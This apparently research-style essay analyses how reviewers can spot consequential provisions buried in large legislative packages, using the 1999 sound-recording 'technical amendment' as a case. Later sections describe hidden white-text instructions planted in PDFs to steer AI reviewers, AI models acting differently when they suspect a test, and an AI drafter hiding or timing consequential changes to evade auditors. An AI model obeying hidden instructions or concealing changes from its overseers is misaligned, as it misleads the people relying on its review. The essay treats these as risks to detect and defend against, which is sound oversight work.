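A ratifier who can read only part of a package needs a good way to choose which part. She can compare the text with the law it changes, look for provisions outside the package's subject, rank provisions by their effects, or check the drafter's summary against the text. Staff can do all four checks by hand, and software now does some of the work. The 1999 clause on sound recordings is a useful test of these checks because Congress passed it as a technical amendment and repealed it within a year.

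### Comparing the text with the law it changes

Bills usually change a law through instructions, such as striking one phrase and inserting another. A reader cannot tell what these instructions do without the old law beside her. Tom Graves, a House Republican, pointed out in Roll Call's *Confused by Congress bills* (2019) that a single "strike this" line could remove 100 pages of law. Comparison software finds each instruction, looks up the section it refers to, makes the edit and shows the result with the changes marked.

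The 1999 clause is in a section of *Public Law 106-113* headed "Technical Amendments", which makes 18 edits to copyright law. The first changes "programing" to "programming". Most of the others replace a word or reorder a phrase. The last inserts "as a sound recording," after "audiovisual work", which means little to anyone who doesn't know the sentence being amended.

Once someone carries out the edit, the new words add sound recordings to a list of nine kinds of commissioned work that can count as made for hire. *Work Made for Hire and Copyright Corrections Act of 2000* (2000), the House Judiciary Committee's report on the repeal, printed the definition as amended. The amended sentence has no comma before the new words and two after them, so perhaps nobody had read it in its final form.

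Comparing the old and new text would have shown that the clause changed a legal definition, but not why the definition mattered. The same technique revealed overlooked changes in company reports that predicted later share prices.

The "Ramseyer rule", which BudgetCounsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI* describes, already required House committees to print comparisons in their reports. But the 1999 clause was added during negotiations between the House and the Senate, not in committee. In 2017 the House adopted a broader rule that called for an electronic comparison of each bill it considered on the floor. It repealed that rule in January 2021 and told its officers to keep developing the comparison software instead, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Project* (2021).

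The software now works, but access is uneven. All House staff can compare two versions of a bill. They must take an online course before they can compare a bill with current law, and more than 400 have done so, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Comparative Print Suite* (2026). More than 70 staff in Senate offices have access through a pilot. The public has no access, as First Branch Forecast's *Congressional Modernization Reaches a Point of Maturity* notes, so the Los Angeles lawyers who spotted the 1999 clause would still have to compare the texts themselves.

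Comparing two versions of a bill is especially useful just before a deadline, when staff may have time to read only what changed overnight. It also reveals deletions, which do not appear in the final text.

The main weakness of comparing a bill with current law is that it misses provisions that override the law without editing it. The 2004 tax-return clause gave congressional aides access "notwithstanding" the laws on disclosure. It changed no words in those laws, so a comparison with them would not have revealed it. The Office of the Clerk warned in 2021 that such free-standing provisions matter as much as amendments to current law, and added a tool for reading the whole bill.

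### Measuring distance from the subject

A subject filter starts with a description of what the package is about, usually its title or stated purpose. Software scores how closely each provision's wording or meaning matches that description and flags the provisions with the lowest scores.

Whether the filter would have flagged the 1999 clause depends on which description of the legislation the clause is compared with. A clause about sound recordings looks out of place in a bill about satellite television, and Salon (2000) called the bill unrelated. But nearly all the provisions around the clause amend copyright or communications law, and they belonged to a larger act called the Intellectual Property and Communications Omnibus Reform Act, so a copyright clause fits the act's title. In a comparison with the whole spending package, the satellite provisions would look as out of place as the clause.

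Drafters also write the titles, so a drafter who expects a subject filter can choose a title broad enough to cover the clause.

A subject filter will produce many false alarms in Congress, because unrelated bills are often combined. In *More Effective Than We Thought*, Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson searched two decades of laws for the text of complete "hitchhikers", bills that become law as provisions of other bills. They report in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* that about half of all the bills that became law were hitchhikers. Their count leaves out bills from earlier Congresses and bills that survived only in part, so it understates how much law is made this way.

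In an extreme case, the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the main US health care reform, became law under the number of a seven-page bill about mortgage help for military personnel. A filter for clauses unrelated to that bill's original subject would have flagged essentially all 900 pages of the final law.

Text matching is more useful for tracing where a provision came from. LegBranch also describes a separate study, co-written by Wilkerson, that compared each section of the Affordable Care Act with the sections of failed bills from the same Congress and found hundreds of connections. Many of the provisions had first appeared in Republican bills, although no Republican voted for the Act. One provision, on nursing home transparency, came out of years of bipartisan committee work. A reviewer who knows this history can worry less about such a provision, even if it has little to do with the rest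 of the package.

The 1999 clause had no such history. According to Salon, Congress held no hearings on it and no member sponsored it. A provision that matches no earlier bill may therefore deserve a closer look. But many routine spending provisions presumably match none either, and a phrase as short as "as a sound recording" is hard to match reliably.

The Congressional Research Service has a program that finds bills contained in longer ones, and a few House staff are trying it out. Human experts decide which texts count as related. Since August 2026, Congress's public website has also marked bills whose text became law inside another bill, according to the Library of Congress' *Congress.gov Enhancements for August of 2026* (2026). The label helps people who study legislation, but it comes too late for anyone deciding how to vote, because the text is already law.

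### Ranking provisions by effect

To rank provisions by effect, a reviewer works out what each one changes, follows its defined terms and cross-references into other laws, and estimates who would gain or lose and by how much. She then starts reading with the highest-ranked provision.

Peters did this for the 1999 clause, though only after it had become law, and traced the definition's effect on performers' right to reclaim their recordings after 35 years. The definition also affects how long copyright lasts, because the term depends on the author's lifespan for an ordinary work but not for a work made for hire.

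Record companies replied that the clause changed little, because a song on an album was already a "contribution to a collective work", which is on the list. Peters left that question to the courts but pointed out that the argument would weaken if people bought single songs online instead of albums. A reviewer can rank the clause without settling the dispute. If it was equally likely to change nothing or to cost performers $100 million, the expected loss would be $50 million, so it would rank far above a corrected spelling.

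Cruder measures of importance, such as length or public spending, would have ranked the clause near the bottom. It inserts four words and mentions no money, and the Congressional Budget Office expected that repealing it would have no significant effect on the federal budget.

Counting what depends on a definition is a better shortcut. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, drew the definitions in a bill as a network, with a link wherever one definition used another defined term. Staff can use the number of links to decide which definitions to check first. The network also shows circular definitions, which may need only a small clarification or may leave a loophole. For the 1999 clause, the network would have had to include existing copyright law, because the clause does not mention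 the 35-year right.

Pham and colleagues applied their methods to 1,804 state and federal bills on AI, but not to the kind of package where a drafter would hide a clause. They excluded about 89 budget bills because these cover so many topics. They also cut the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI-related terms, which kept 23% of the text on average. This made sense for studying AI policy, but it would probably remove an unrelated rider.

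Maryland's state government uses a language model to score every bill's relevance to more than 120 state bodies, according to the Maryland State Innovation Team's *Maryland Legi-Assist*. Apolitical's *Legi-Assist* says this makes an agency less likely to overlook a duty buried deep in a bill. The system resembles sending each provision to the people it affects, but performers are not a state agency, so to protect them someone would have to think of them in advance and write a profile of their interests.

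Ranking by effect is the most promising check for the 1999 clause, but it requires the most knowledge. The reviewer has to know the relevant law and decide whose losses count. If she misjudges the effect, she may rank the clause so low that she stops reading before she reaches it.

### Checking the drafter's summary

To check a summary properly, a reviewer has to find support in the text for each claim in the summary and also confirm that the summary mentions each important provision. The first check exposes false claims, and the second exposes omissions, which are more useful to a drafter who wants to hide something.

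In 1999 the drafter summarized the section with the heading "Technical Amendments". At least 16 of the 18 edits fit that heading, so a reviewer who judged the section as a whole would probably have accepted it. She would have had to judge each edit separately to see that adding a category to a legal definition is a different kind of change from correcting a spelling.

Other explanations would not have helped her, because they agreed with the heading and all came from people who had worked on the text. The House Judiciary Committee later cited the negotiators' report as an example of the view that the clause was technical. Salon reported that Mitch Glazier had described the clause to congressional assistants in much the same way.

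Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, used a language model to check ministers' promises against the text of three Greek laws. They took three promises about each law from ministers' speeches. The model classified two of the nine promises as fulfilled, two as contradicted and five as left to later ministerial decisions. The sample is tiny, and because the method starts from the speeches, it cannot find a provision that no minister mentioned.

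The reviewer must know which provisions are important before she can look for omissions, so she needs the ranking by effect first. Even then, the check may fail if the summary is vague. In 1999, the summary "Makes various changes to copyright law" would have been true and would have covered every edit in the section.

### A hundred flags for four provisions

The easiest way to look for riders is to search for the words drafters use to write them. Wallner (2018), in *How to spot policy riders in appropriations bills*, lists twelve search terms, including "notwithstanding", "unless" and "is amended". Wallner intends the list to help senators find provisions that break the rule against legislating in spending bills, so that they can gain some leverage by threatening to object. Wallner warns that some of the terms also appear in provisions that break no rule.

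A search for "is amended" would have found the 1999 clause, but also most of the sections around it, because the bill's purpose was to amend other laws.

False alarms become a serious problem when consequential provisions are rare. Suppose a package has 2,000 provisions, of which 4 are consequential. A detector that catches 90% of the consequential provisions and wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 4 true flags and 100 false ones. If it wrongly flags only 0.5%, the number of false flags falls to about 10.

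Suppose also that the reviewer has time to read 40 provisions properly and, if more than 40 are flagged, picks 40 of them at random.

| Detector | Flags | Share that are true | Chance that she reads a given consequential provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2% |
| Wrongly flags 5% | 103 | 3% | 35% |
| Wrongly flags 0.5% | 14 | 26% | 90% |
| Wrongly flags 5%, in a package twice as long | 203 | 2% | 18% |

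Even the detector with 100 false alarms makes her far more likely to read the right provision. But the false alarms now matter more than the misses. If that detector caught all 4 consequential provisions instead of 90% of them, her chance would rise only from 35% to 39%. Cutting the false alarms from 100 to 10 instead would raise it to 90%.

These figures hold only if she recognises a consequential provision when she reads it. She may fail to do so after dozens of false alarms, because people are worse at noticing rare targets. If she wrongly dismissed three in ten true flags, the better detector's 90% would fall to 63%.

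The last row of the table assumes that the extra 2,000 provisions are no more suspicious than the rest. But a drafter who knew how the detector worked could use up the reviewer's time with far less text by writing harmless provisions that were sure to set it off.

Combining checks helps less than one might hope. Suppose two checks each catch 90% of consequential clauses and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, and their errors are independent. If the reviewer reads only the clauses that both checks flag, she gets about 8 flags, 3 of them correct. But a drafter then has to get a clause past only one check, and the 1999 clause could have passed the subject filter. If she reads every clause that either check flags, she misses almost nothing but has 199 flags to read. It may be better to add up each clause's scores, giving the most weight to its likely effect, and read from the highest total down.

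Error rates for such tools are hard to find. Data Coalition's *What is Version Control?* quotes an early report from the House Clerk that the comparison software had "a high degree of accuracy", which refers to how well it interprets amendments. The software could interpret all 18 edits of 1999 correctly without indicating that the last one mattered.

DaylightGov's *2026 Funding Bill for Commerce, Justice, and Science Agencies* comes closer to what a reviewer needs. The website, which explains US bills in plain language, flags "buried provisions" that do not match a bill's stated purpose or that repeat language from bills that failed on their own. It flagged nine in this bill and gave a reason and the exact text for each, but did not include an error rate.

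A reviewer would want to know about some of the nine, such as a ban on spending money to require export licences for certain gun parts sent to Canada. Others look routine, such as a clause that lets a parole commissioner stay in office until a successor arrives. DaylightGov also flagged limits on how the Justice Department may use its funds, although the bill funds that department. The reasons for those flags concern the First Amendment, which is not part of the stated criterion.

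At least one of DaylightGov's explanations seems to be wrong. It describes a clause on the boards of legal aid groups as a permanent change, but the clause begins "For purposes of this Act", which suggests it applies only to the money in that bill. Because the site prints the text under each flag, readers can catch such mistakes.

The Greek study shows that a count of flags means little unless someone checks whether they are right. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used the language model Llama 3.3 to look for ambiguities in the 20 laws that parliament debated most. It flagged 312, while a search for 59 patterns of wording flagged 214. The two methods agreed on more than 70% of the cases of vague terms and of details left to ministers.

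Those two categories made up 70% of the model's flags, or about 218, nearly the same number as the pattern search found in total. Almost all of the model's extra flags were therefore circular references and contradictory clauses. Antonakaki and Ioannidis have less confidence in these categories. For example, they expect that the model mistook some delayed starting dates for contradictions. No legal expert had checked the flags, so the extra 98 could be mostly discoveries or mostly errors.

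An ambiguous clause is not necessarily consequential. A law may promise action within a "reasonable" time without anyone hiding anything, whereas the 1999 clause was consequential even though it was short and clear.

### How an AI reviewer can miss the clause

An AI reviewer can read all 2,000 provisions, so limited time is no longer a problem. But it can still share the drafter's blind spots, especially if both are copies of one model. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of harmful clauses will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

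Running one model several times does not make its errors independent. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran their model three times on five of the laws, and each category's share of the flags varied by no more than about three percentage points. The model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes each time. Using a model from another company should help, although people and Anthropic's classifier missed many of the same dangerous commands.

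It may also help to give the reviewer a different task from the drafter's. If a user asks a model whether the 1999 section is technical, it may agree with the heading. She could instead ask it to find anything a performer's lawyer would object to, which gives it a reason to check how the definition affects the rest of copyright law.

Ordinary software can catch some of an AI reviewer's mistakes. *LLM Reliability and Guardrails*, the documentation for one developer's spending-bill reader, describes a design in which the model extracts the provisions once and conventional code checks the results. Such code can check whether a sum of money appears in the bill, but not whether the model was right to class a provision as routine.

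Provisions that do harm only in combination are harder to find. A package of 2,000 provisions contains about two million pairs. A reviewer that wrongly flagged 0.5% of them would produce 10,000 false alarms. If it examined only pairs linked by a defined term or a cross-reference, and each provision had five such links, it would check 5,000 pairs and produce about 25 false alarms at the same error rate. A network like the one Pham and colleagues drew could supply the links.

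But provisions can interact without sharing any terms. One might give tenants a right to complain to a housing office, and another, 300 pages later, might abolish the office's budget under a different name. Many AI tools would never process the two together, because they split long documents into pieces. The public question-and-answer tool that Antonakaki and Ioannidis built retrieves six passages by default and gives the model at most 4,000 characters of them, well under two pages. Current models can take in far more text at once, but a model given both provisions may still fail to connect them.

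A drafter can also try to steer an AI reviewer with instructions hidden in the document. A person reading a PDF cannot see white text on a white page, but software that extracts the text will pass it to the AI system with the rest. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) found hidden instructions in CVs, academic papers, theses and web pages. Almost all of those in CVs told the AI system to recommend the candidate or do something similar. Anyone who submits a contract or a draft law as a PDF could hide instructions in it the same way.

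Murray's detector, PhantomLint, looks for passages that resemble instructions to an AI system. It then scans an image of that part of the page and reports any words in the file that are not visible in the image. It found the hidden text in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different ways of hiding it. Across 3,402 documents, its false alarm rate was about 0.09%. Hidden instructions are much easier to detect than consequential clauses, because an honest drafter has little reason to put invisible instructions in a document.

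The detector's standard list of suspicious phrases mostly covers job applications and paper reviews, so a ratifier would need to adapt it for legislation. A simpler precaution is to give the AI reviewer only the words a person can see on the page.

That would not protect an AI reviewer from a misleading heading, which everyone can see. The heading "Technical Amendments" steered human reviewers in 1999 and could steer an AI reviewer too. The ratifier could remove headings and explanatory notes before the AI reviewer reads the text, much as Anthropic withholds an agent's own explanations from its automatic check. Headings sometimes help a reader understand a provision, so it would be worth running the review both with and without them and looking closely at any provision that seems routine only with its heading.

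## Measuring reviewers and watching the drafter's pattern

A ratifier who cannot understand every clause can still measure how often her reviewers miss things and look at when and where a drafter's consequential changes tend to appear. Neither method requires her to know which clause is dangerous.

Asking reviewers how well they are doing is not a reliable way to measure their performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 study of how people oversee AI agents, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left a defect with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some had run only generic checks, and others had seen evidence of the defect and misread it.

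### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have used planted tests for at least twenty years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether the threat was a projection. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

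Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the projected ones. Planted tests are useful for comparing reviewers and following them over time, but they overstate how much reviewers catch.

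In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate 600 projected images, and about a third looked artificial or implausible. A bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, for example. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers estimated that without badly aligned threats, the miss rate at the airport would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

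Planted tests can also make reviewers better, at least at finding what the tests contain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters, and added extra targets among the real trials. The students then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. But when every planted target was the same letter, they got no better at finding the other target letter. Planting clauses about first-born children might therefore teach reviewers to spot absurd clauses without helping them spot a changed definition.

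Realistic tests may be especially hard to write when the drafter is an AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in AI-generated research may not resemble human errors, and that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges. One answer is to have an AI system write the tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes instructing an AI system to sabotage work in a copy of a company's research environment, then reporting how much of the sabotage the company's oversight catches. It rates the proposal's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because the copy has to mirror the real environment.

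### Planting a clause in a package

For a package of rules, an organiser independent of both the drafter and the reviewers could alter a few provisions in a copy of the text and seal a list of the changes. The reviewers would mark everything they would question in the copy. The organiser would then open the list and give the reviewers the original wording of the altered provisions, since they would still have to review it.

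A planted clause must never take effect, so the ratifier should vote only on the drafter's original text, after a line-by-line comparison has confirmed that it contains no tests. The Tornado Cash attacker exploited a difference between the program that voters had reviewed and the one that ran, and planted tests deliberately create a similar difference. They also let a dishonest drafter who is caught with a real rider claim that it was a test. Publishing the sealed list of tests after the review would expose that lie.

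The planted changes should vary in size. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, researchers planted errors in the system's ratings and showed the ratings to experts. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings, so a test should include some harmless changes too.

Noticing an error did not always lead the experts to act on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI rating contained a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was correct. A test on a package should record whether a reviewer's objection reaches the ratifier and whether the ratifier would then have removed the clause.

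*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies test their staff by planting flawed AI proposals among the decisions reserved for people, such as whether to release a model. The companies would then report how many of the flawed proposals their staff overrode. American clinical laboratories are already tested in a similar way. They must process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them, alongside samples from real patients. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what AI companies' automatic monitors flag.

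### How many tests are enough?

If reviewers catch every one of 60 planted clauses, their true miss rate is probably below 5%. With a miss rate of exactly 5%, they would catch all 60 only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Under the statistical "rule of three", if there are no failures in *n* tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would therefore take 300 tests without a miss. A single miss in 60 raises the limit from 5% to about 8%.

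Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such trials, warns that the result also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. Likewise, passing 60 easy tests shows only that reviewers catch easy clauses.

Poor review shows up much sooner. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of dangerous items, as in Anthropic's planted-command test, would miss at least one of the first two such items 98% of the time.

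Sixty tests spread over ten reviewers provide some information about the group but little about any one reviewer. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, it took 93 to 189 images per screener before about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend a higher standard, which took 159 to 324 images, for scores that affect anyone's job.

Sixty tests at the airport's rate of about 3% would require roughly 2,000 provisions. A coding agent's user may see 2,000 requests in a few weeks, but a legislative committee might need several packages to reach that number, and its members may change in the meantime.

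Frequent tests can also show when reviewers need a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study of projected threats in which screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more of the threats after ten minutes.

### Studying a few provisions in depth

Planted tests measure the reviewers, so checking the drafter's own text takes a separate random audit. After the drafter files a final version, someone picks a few provisions at random, and specialists study each one, following its definitions and cross-references into other laws. The selection has to come after the filing because otherwise the drafter could move a clause out of the sampled provisions.

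*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 controls and recognises a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance (8/20 × 0.8) of catching a given deficient control in one audit, and a 69% chance if the deficiency stays in place for three annual audits.

Breadth and depth count equally in this formula. In 200 minutes, an auditor could spend five minutes on each of 40 provisions or 40 minutes on each of five. Under the second plan she reads an eighth as many provisions, so she catches more only if the extra time makes her more than eight times as likely to recognise the harm. The extra time might help that much with the 1999 clause on sound recordings, whose effect depends on other parts of copyright law, but it would not with a clause that gives senators $500,000.

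Random audits are a poor way to find one particular clause. An audit of five provisions out of 400 has a 1.25% chance of including it. Even if a drafter hid one clause in each of 50 packages, the audits would have only a 47% chance of including at least one. The ratifier can improve these odds by giving provisions that are likely to have larger effects a higher chance of selection, as long as every provision has some chance.

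Random audits are better at exposing widespread problems than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that auditors question the people responsible for AI-assisted work to check whether they understand what they approved. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

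Under the proposal, the people responsible get no warning while the auditors prepare, and the meeting follows too soon for them to learn what they don't know. They must answer without AI help, and auditors can leave the agenda to expose rehearsed answers. A failed audit stops any release that depends on the work until somebody fixes the problem. Repeated failures can force a company to withdraw earlier releases.

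An audit after approval removes one advantage that a deadline gives the drafter, because the specialists can take as long as they need. But it helps only if someone can still undo the provision. An audit in early 2000 could have caught the clause on sound recordings years before any performer lost rights. An audit of the rule on interim prosecutors would have had to happen before the Justice Department used the rule.

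Auditors also need a reason to keep looking when they rarely find anything. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin et al., 2026) models this problem for an AI system and its auditor. For example, suppose an auditor loses 1 point for each audit and gains 10 for each bad proposal she catches. She gains from auditing only if more than 10% of proposals are bad. A drafter who gains 2 points from each bad proposal, but loses 10 if an auditor checks it, will avoid bad proposals only if auditors check more than 20% of proposals.

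At the balance point, 10% of proposals are bad and auditors check 20% of them. Doubling the penalty to 20 makes the drafter easier to deter, so auditors halve the share they check, and the share of bad proposals stays at 10%. In practice the two sides may keep adjusting to each other without settling at this point. A ratifier can avoid the problem by fixing the number of audits in advance. She could also plant tests for the auditors, so that careful ones always have something to find.

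### When the consequential changes arrive

A drafter's proposals can form a suspicious pattern even if each looks innocent. For example, a drafter might send 20 proposals before a deadline, and reviewers might later judge 8 of them consequential.

| Arrival | Consequential | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 48 hours | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Earlier | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 20 |

If timing had nothing to do with importance, we would expect two or three of the last six proposals to be consequential. Of the 38,760 ways to choose six proposals from 20, 700 include at least five of the eight consequential ones, so chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 1.8% of the time.

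This is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove intent. Although the calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, there could still be an honest one. For example, negotiators often settle the hardest questions last, and those tend to be the consequential ones. Drug regulators face a similar problem when several patients fall ill after taking the same medicine. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide to such investigations, treats the probability that a cluster arose by chance as only one of several kinds of evidence.

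The 1.8% is also not the probability that the drafter is innocent. If one drafter in 20 deliberately delays consequential changes, half of those drafters show this pattern, and 10% of the others show it because of honest late deals, then only about 21% of the drafters who show the pattern are guilty.

The drafter's working files could help distinguish between the explanations by showing whether a provision had to arrive late because the parties only agreed on it at midnight, or had been finished two weeks earlier. It would also help to know whether the drafter files late only when there is opposition to avoid, as Djourelova and Durante found with presidents' executive orders.

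The same test works for placement. If provisions were placed at random, a drafter's five consequential provisions would all fall in the last quarter of a long text about once in a thousand times. But many drafters put miscellaneous provisions at the end by convention, so the fair comparison is with other drafters' texts. Large packages naturally contain more consequential changes than small ones, so when comparing packages of different sizes, the investigator should use the share of provisions that are consequential, not the number.

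These tests are easy to misuse, because someone who tries windows of 24, 48 and 72 hours, then placement, then package size, will eventually find a suspicious pattern by chance. The investigator should choose the tests beforehand, and the people who decide which proposals are consequential should not know when each one arrived. Even then, an institution that ran the test on 100 drafters whose timing was random could expect one or two to look this suspicious.

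If the drafter is an AI, the ratifier can also run an experiment. She can give copies of the same system the same task, tell half of them that the vote is tomorrow and the other half that it is next month, and see whether the consequential changes move. A difference would show that the deadline affects what the system writes, though not why. Finding no difference would be less informative, because AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues point out.

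### Two requests to make of the drafter

A ratifier can ask the drafter to submit a suspicious provision on its own. If the drafter agrees and the provision passes, the separate vote has only taken extra time. If it fails, it needed the package to pass, but that also happens in every logroll, so failure alone doesn't show abuse. The drafter may also have a good reason to refuse, such as that the provision funds another part of the package. The ratifier can then ask what the provision's opponents received for accepting it. If the bargain was genuine, someone other than the drafter can confirm its terms.

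The ratifier can also ask for the shortest text that would have the same effect. The 60-word paragraph on tax returns in the 2004 spending bill might have become "Agents of the two Appropriations chairmen may see any tax return, and no privacy law applies to them." Few of the 17 aides who reportedly read the original would have overlooked this version, and the tax officials who drafted the original might have noticed their mistake.

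If the drafter writes the short version, the drafter can still leave something out of it. The ratifier could remove the incentive to do so by making the short version binding, so that anything in the long text that goes beyond it has no effect. She could also ask a different person or AI system to write a full text from the short version and compare the result with the original. Any provision that appears only in the original needs an explanation.

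A drafter's failure to produce a short version is weak evidence of bad faith. Some tax rules cannot be shortened without changing what they do. The drafter may also not understand the text well enough to restate it, which is increasingly likely when an AI system wrote it. That lack of understanding would be a good reason to delay approval even if nobody was hiding anything.

### Drafters who adapt

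A capable drafter will learn how these checks work. It can spread its consequential changes over time, move them away from the back pages and prepare a plausible short version. In the timing example, swapping two of the five late consequential proposals for routine ones would be enough to hide the pattern, because three or more consequential proposals would land in the last 48 hours by chance about 46% of the time.

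But the drafter would then have to send those two proposals while reviewers still had time to read them. To avoid a check, a drafter often has to give up part of the tactic that the check was designed to detect.

A drafter also cannot adapt to a lottery held after it files the text. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a paper on audits of people who game automated decisions, cites research showing that randomised rules reduce the advantage from gaming. Randomness still needs to be combined with penalties. At the 32% catch rate in the audit example, a penalty of just over twice the gain would deter a drafter, but at 1.25% it would have to be 79 times the gain, so a small lottery deters little by itself.

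It is less clear what would penalise an AI system. The ratifier could move its work to another company's system and recheck everything that copies of the same model had written for her, which would give the model's developer a strong reason to prevent such behaviour. Training the model against whatever the auditors catch is riskier, because it may learn to hide things they don't catch. Agarwal and colleagues try to counter this by training the auditor as well and adjusting both sides' rewards as they adapt. In a small coding model, this reduced wrong answers by up to 52% compared with their best alternative, but they did not test it on hidden provisions.

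A lottery does not protect against clauses that specialists would misjudge even after studying them. The reply to the adaptation objection is therefore fairly strong when the drafter is about as able as the auditors, and it weakens as the drafter becomes more able than they are.

A drafter with a must-pass package can adapt more simply by no longer hiding the provision, because detection does not reduce the drafter's leverage. When the House voted to end the shutdown in November 2025, members knew the package included the senators' right to sue and approved it anyway.
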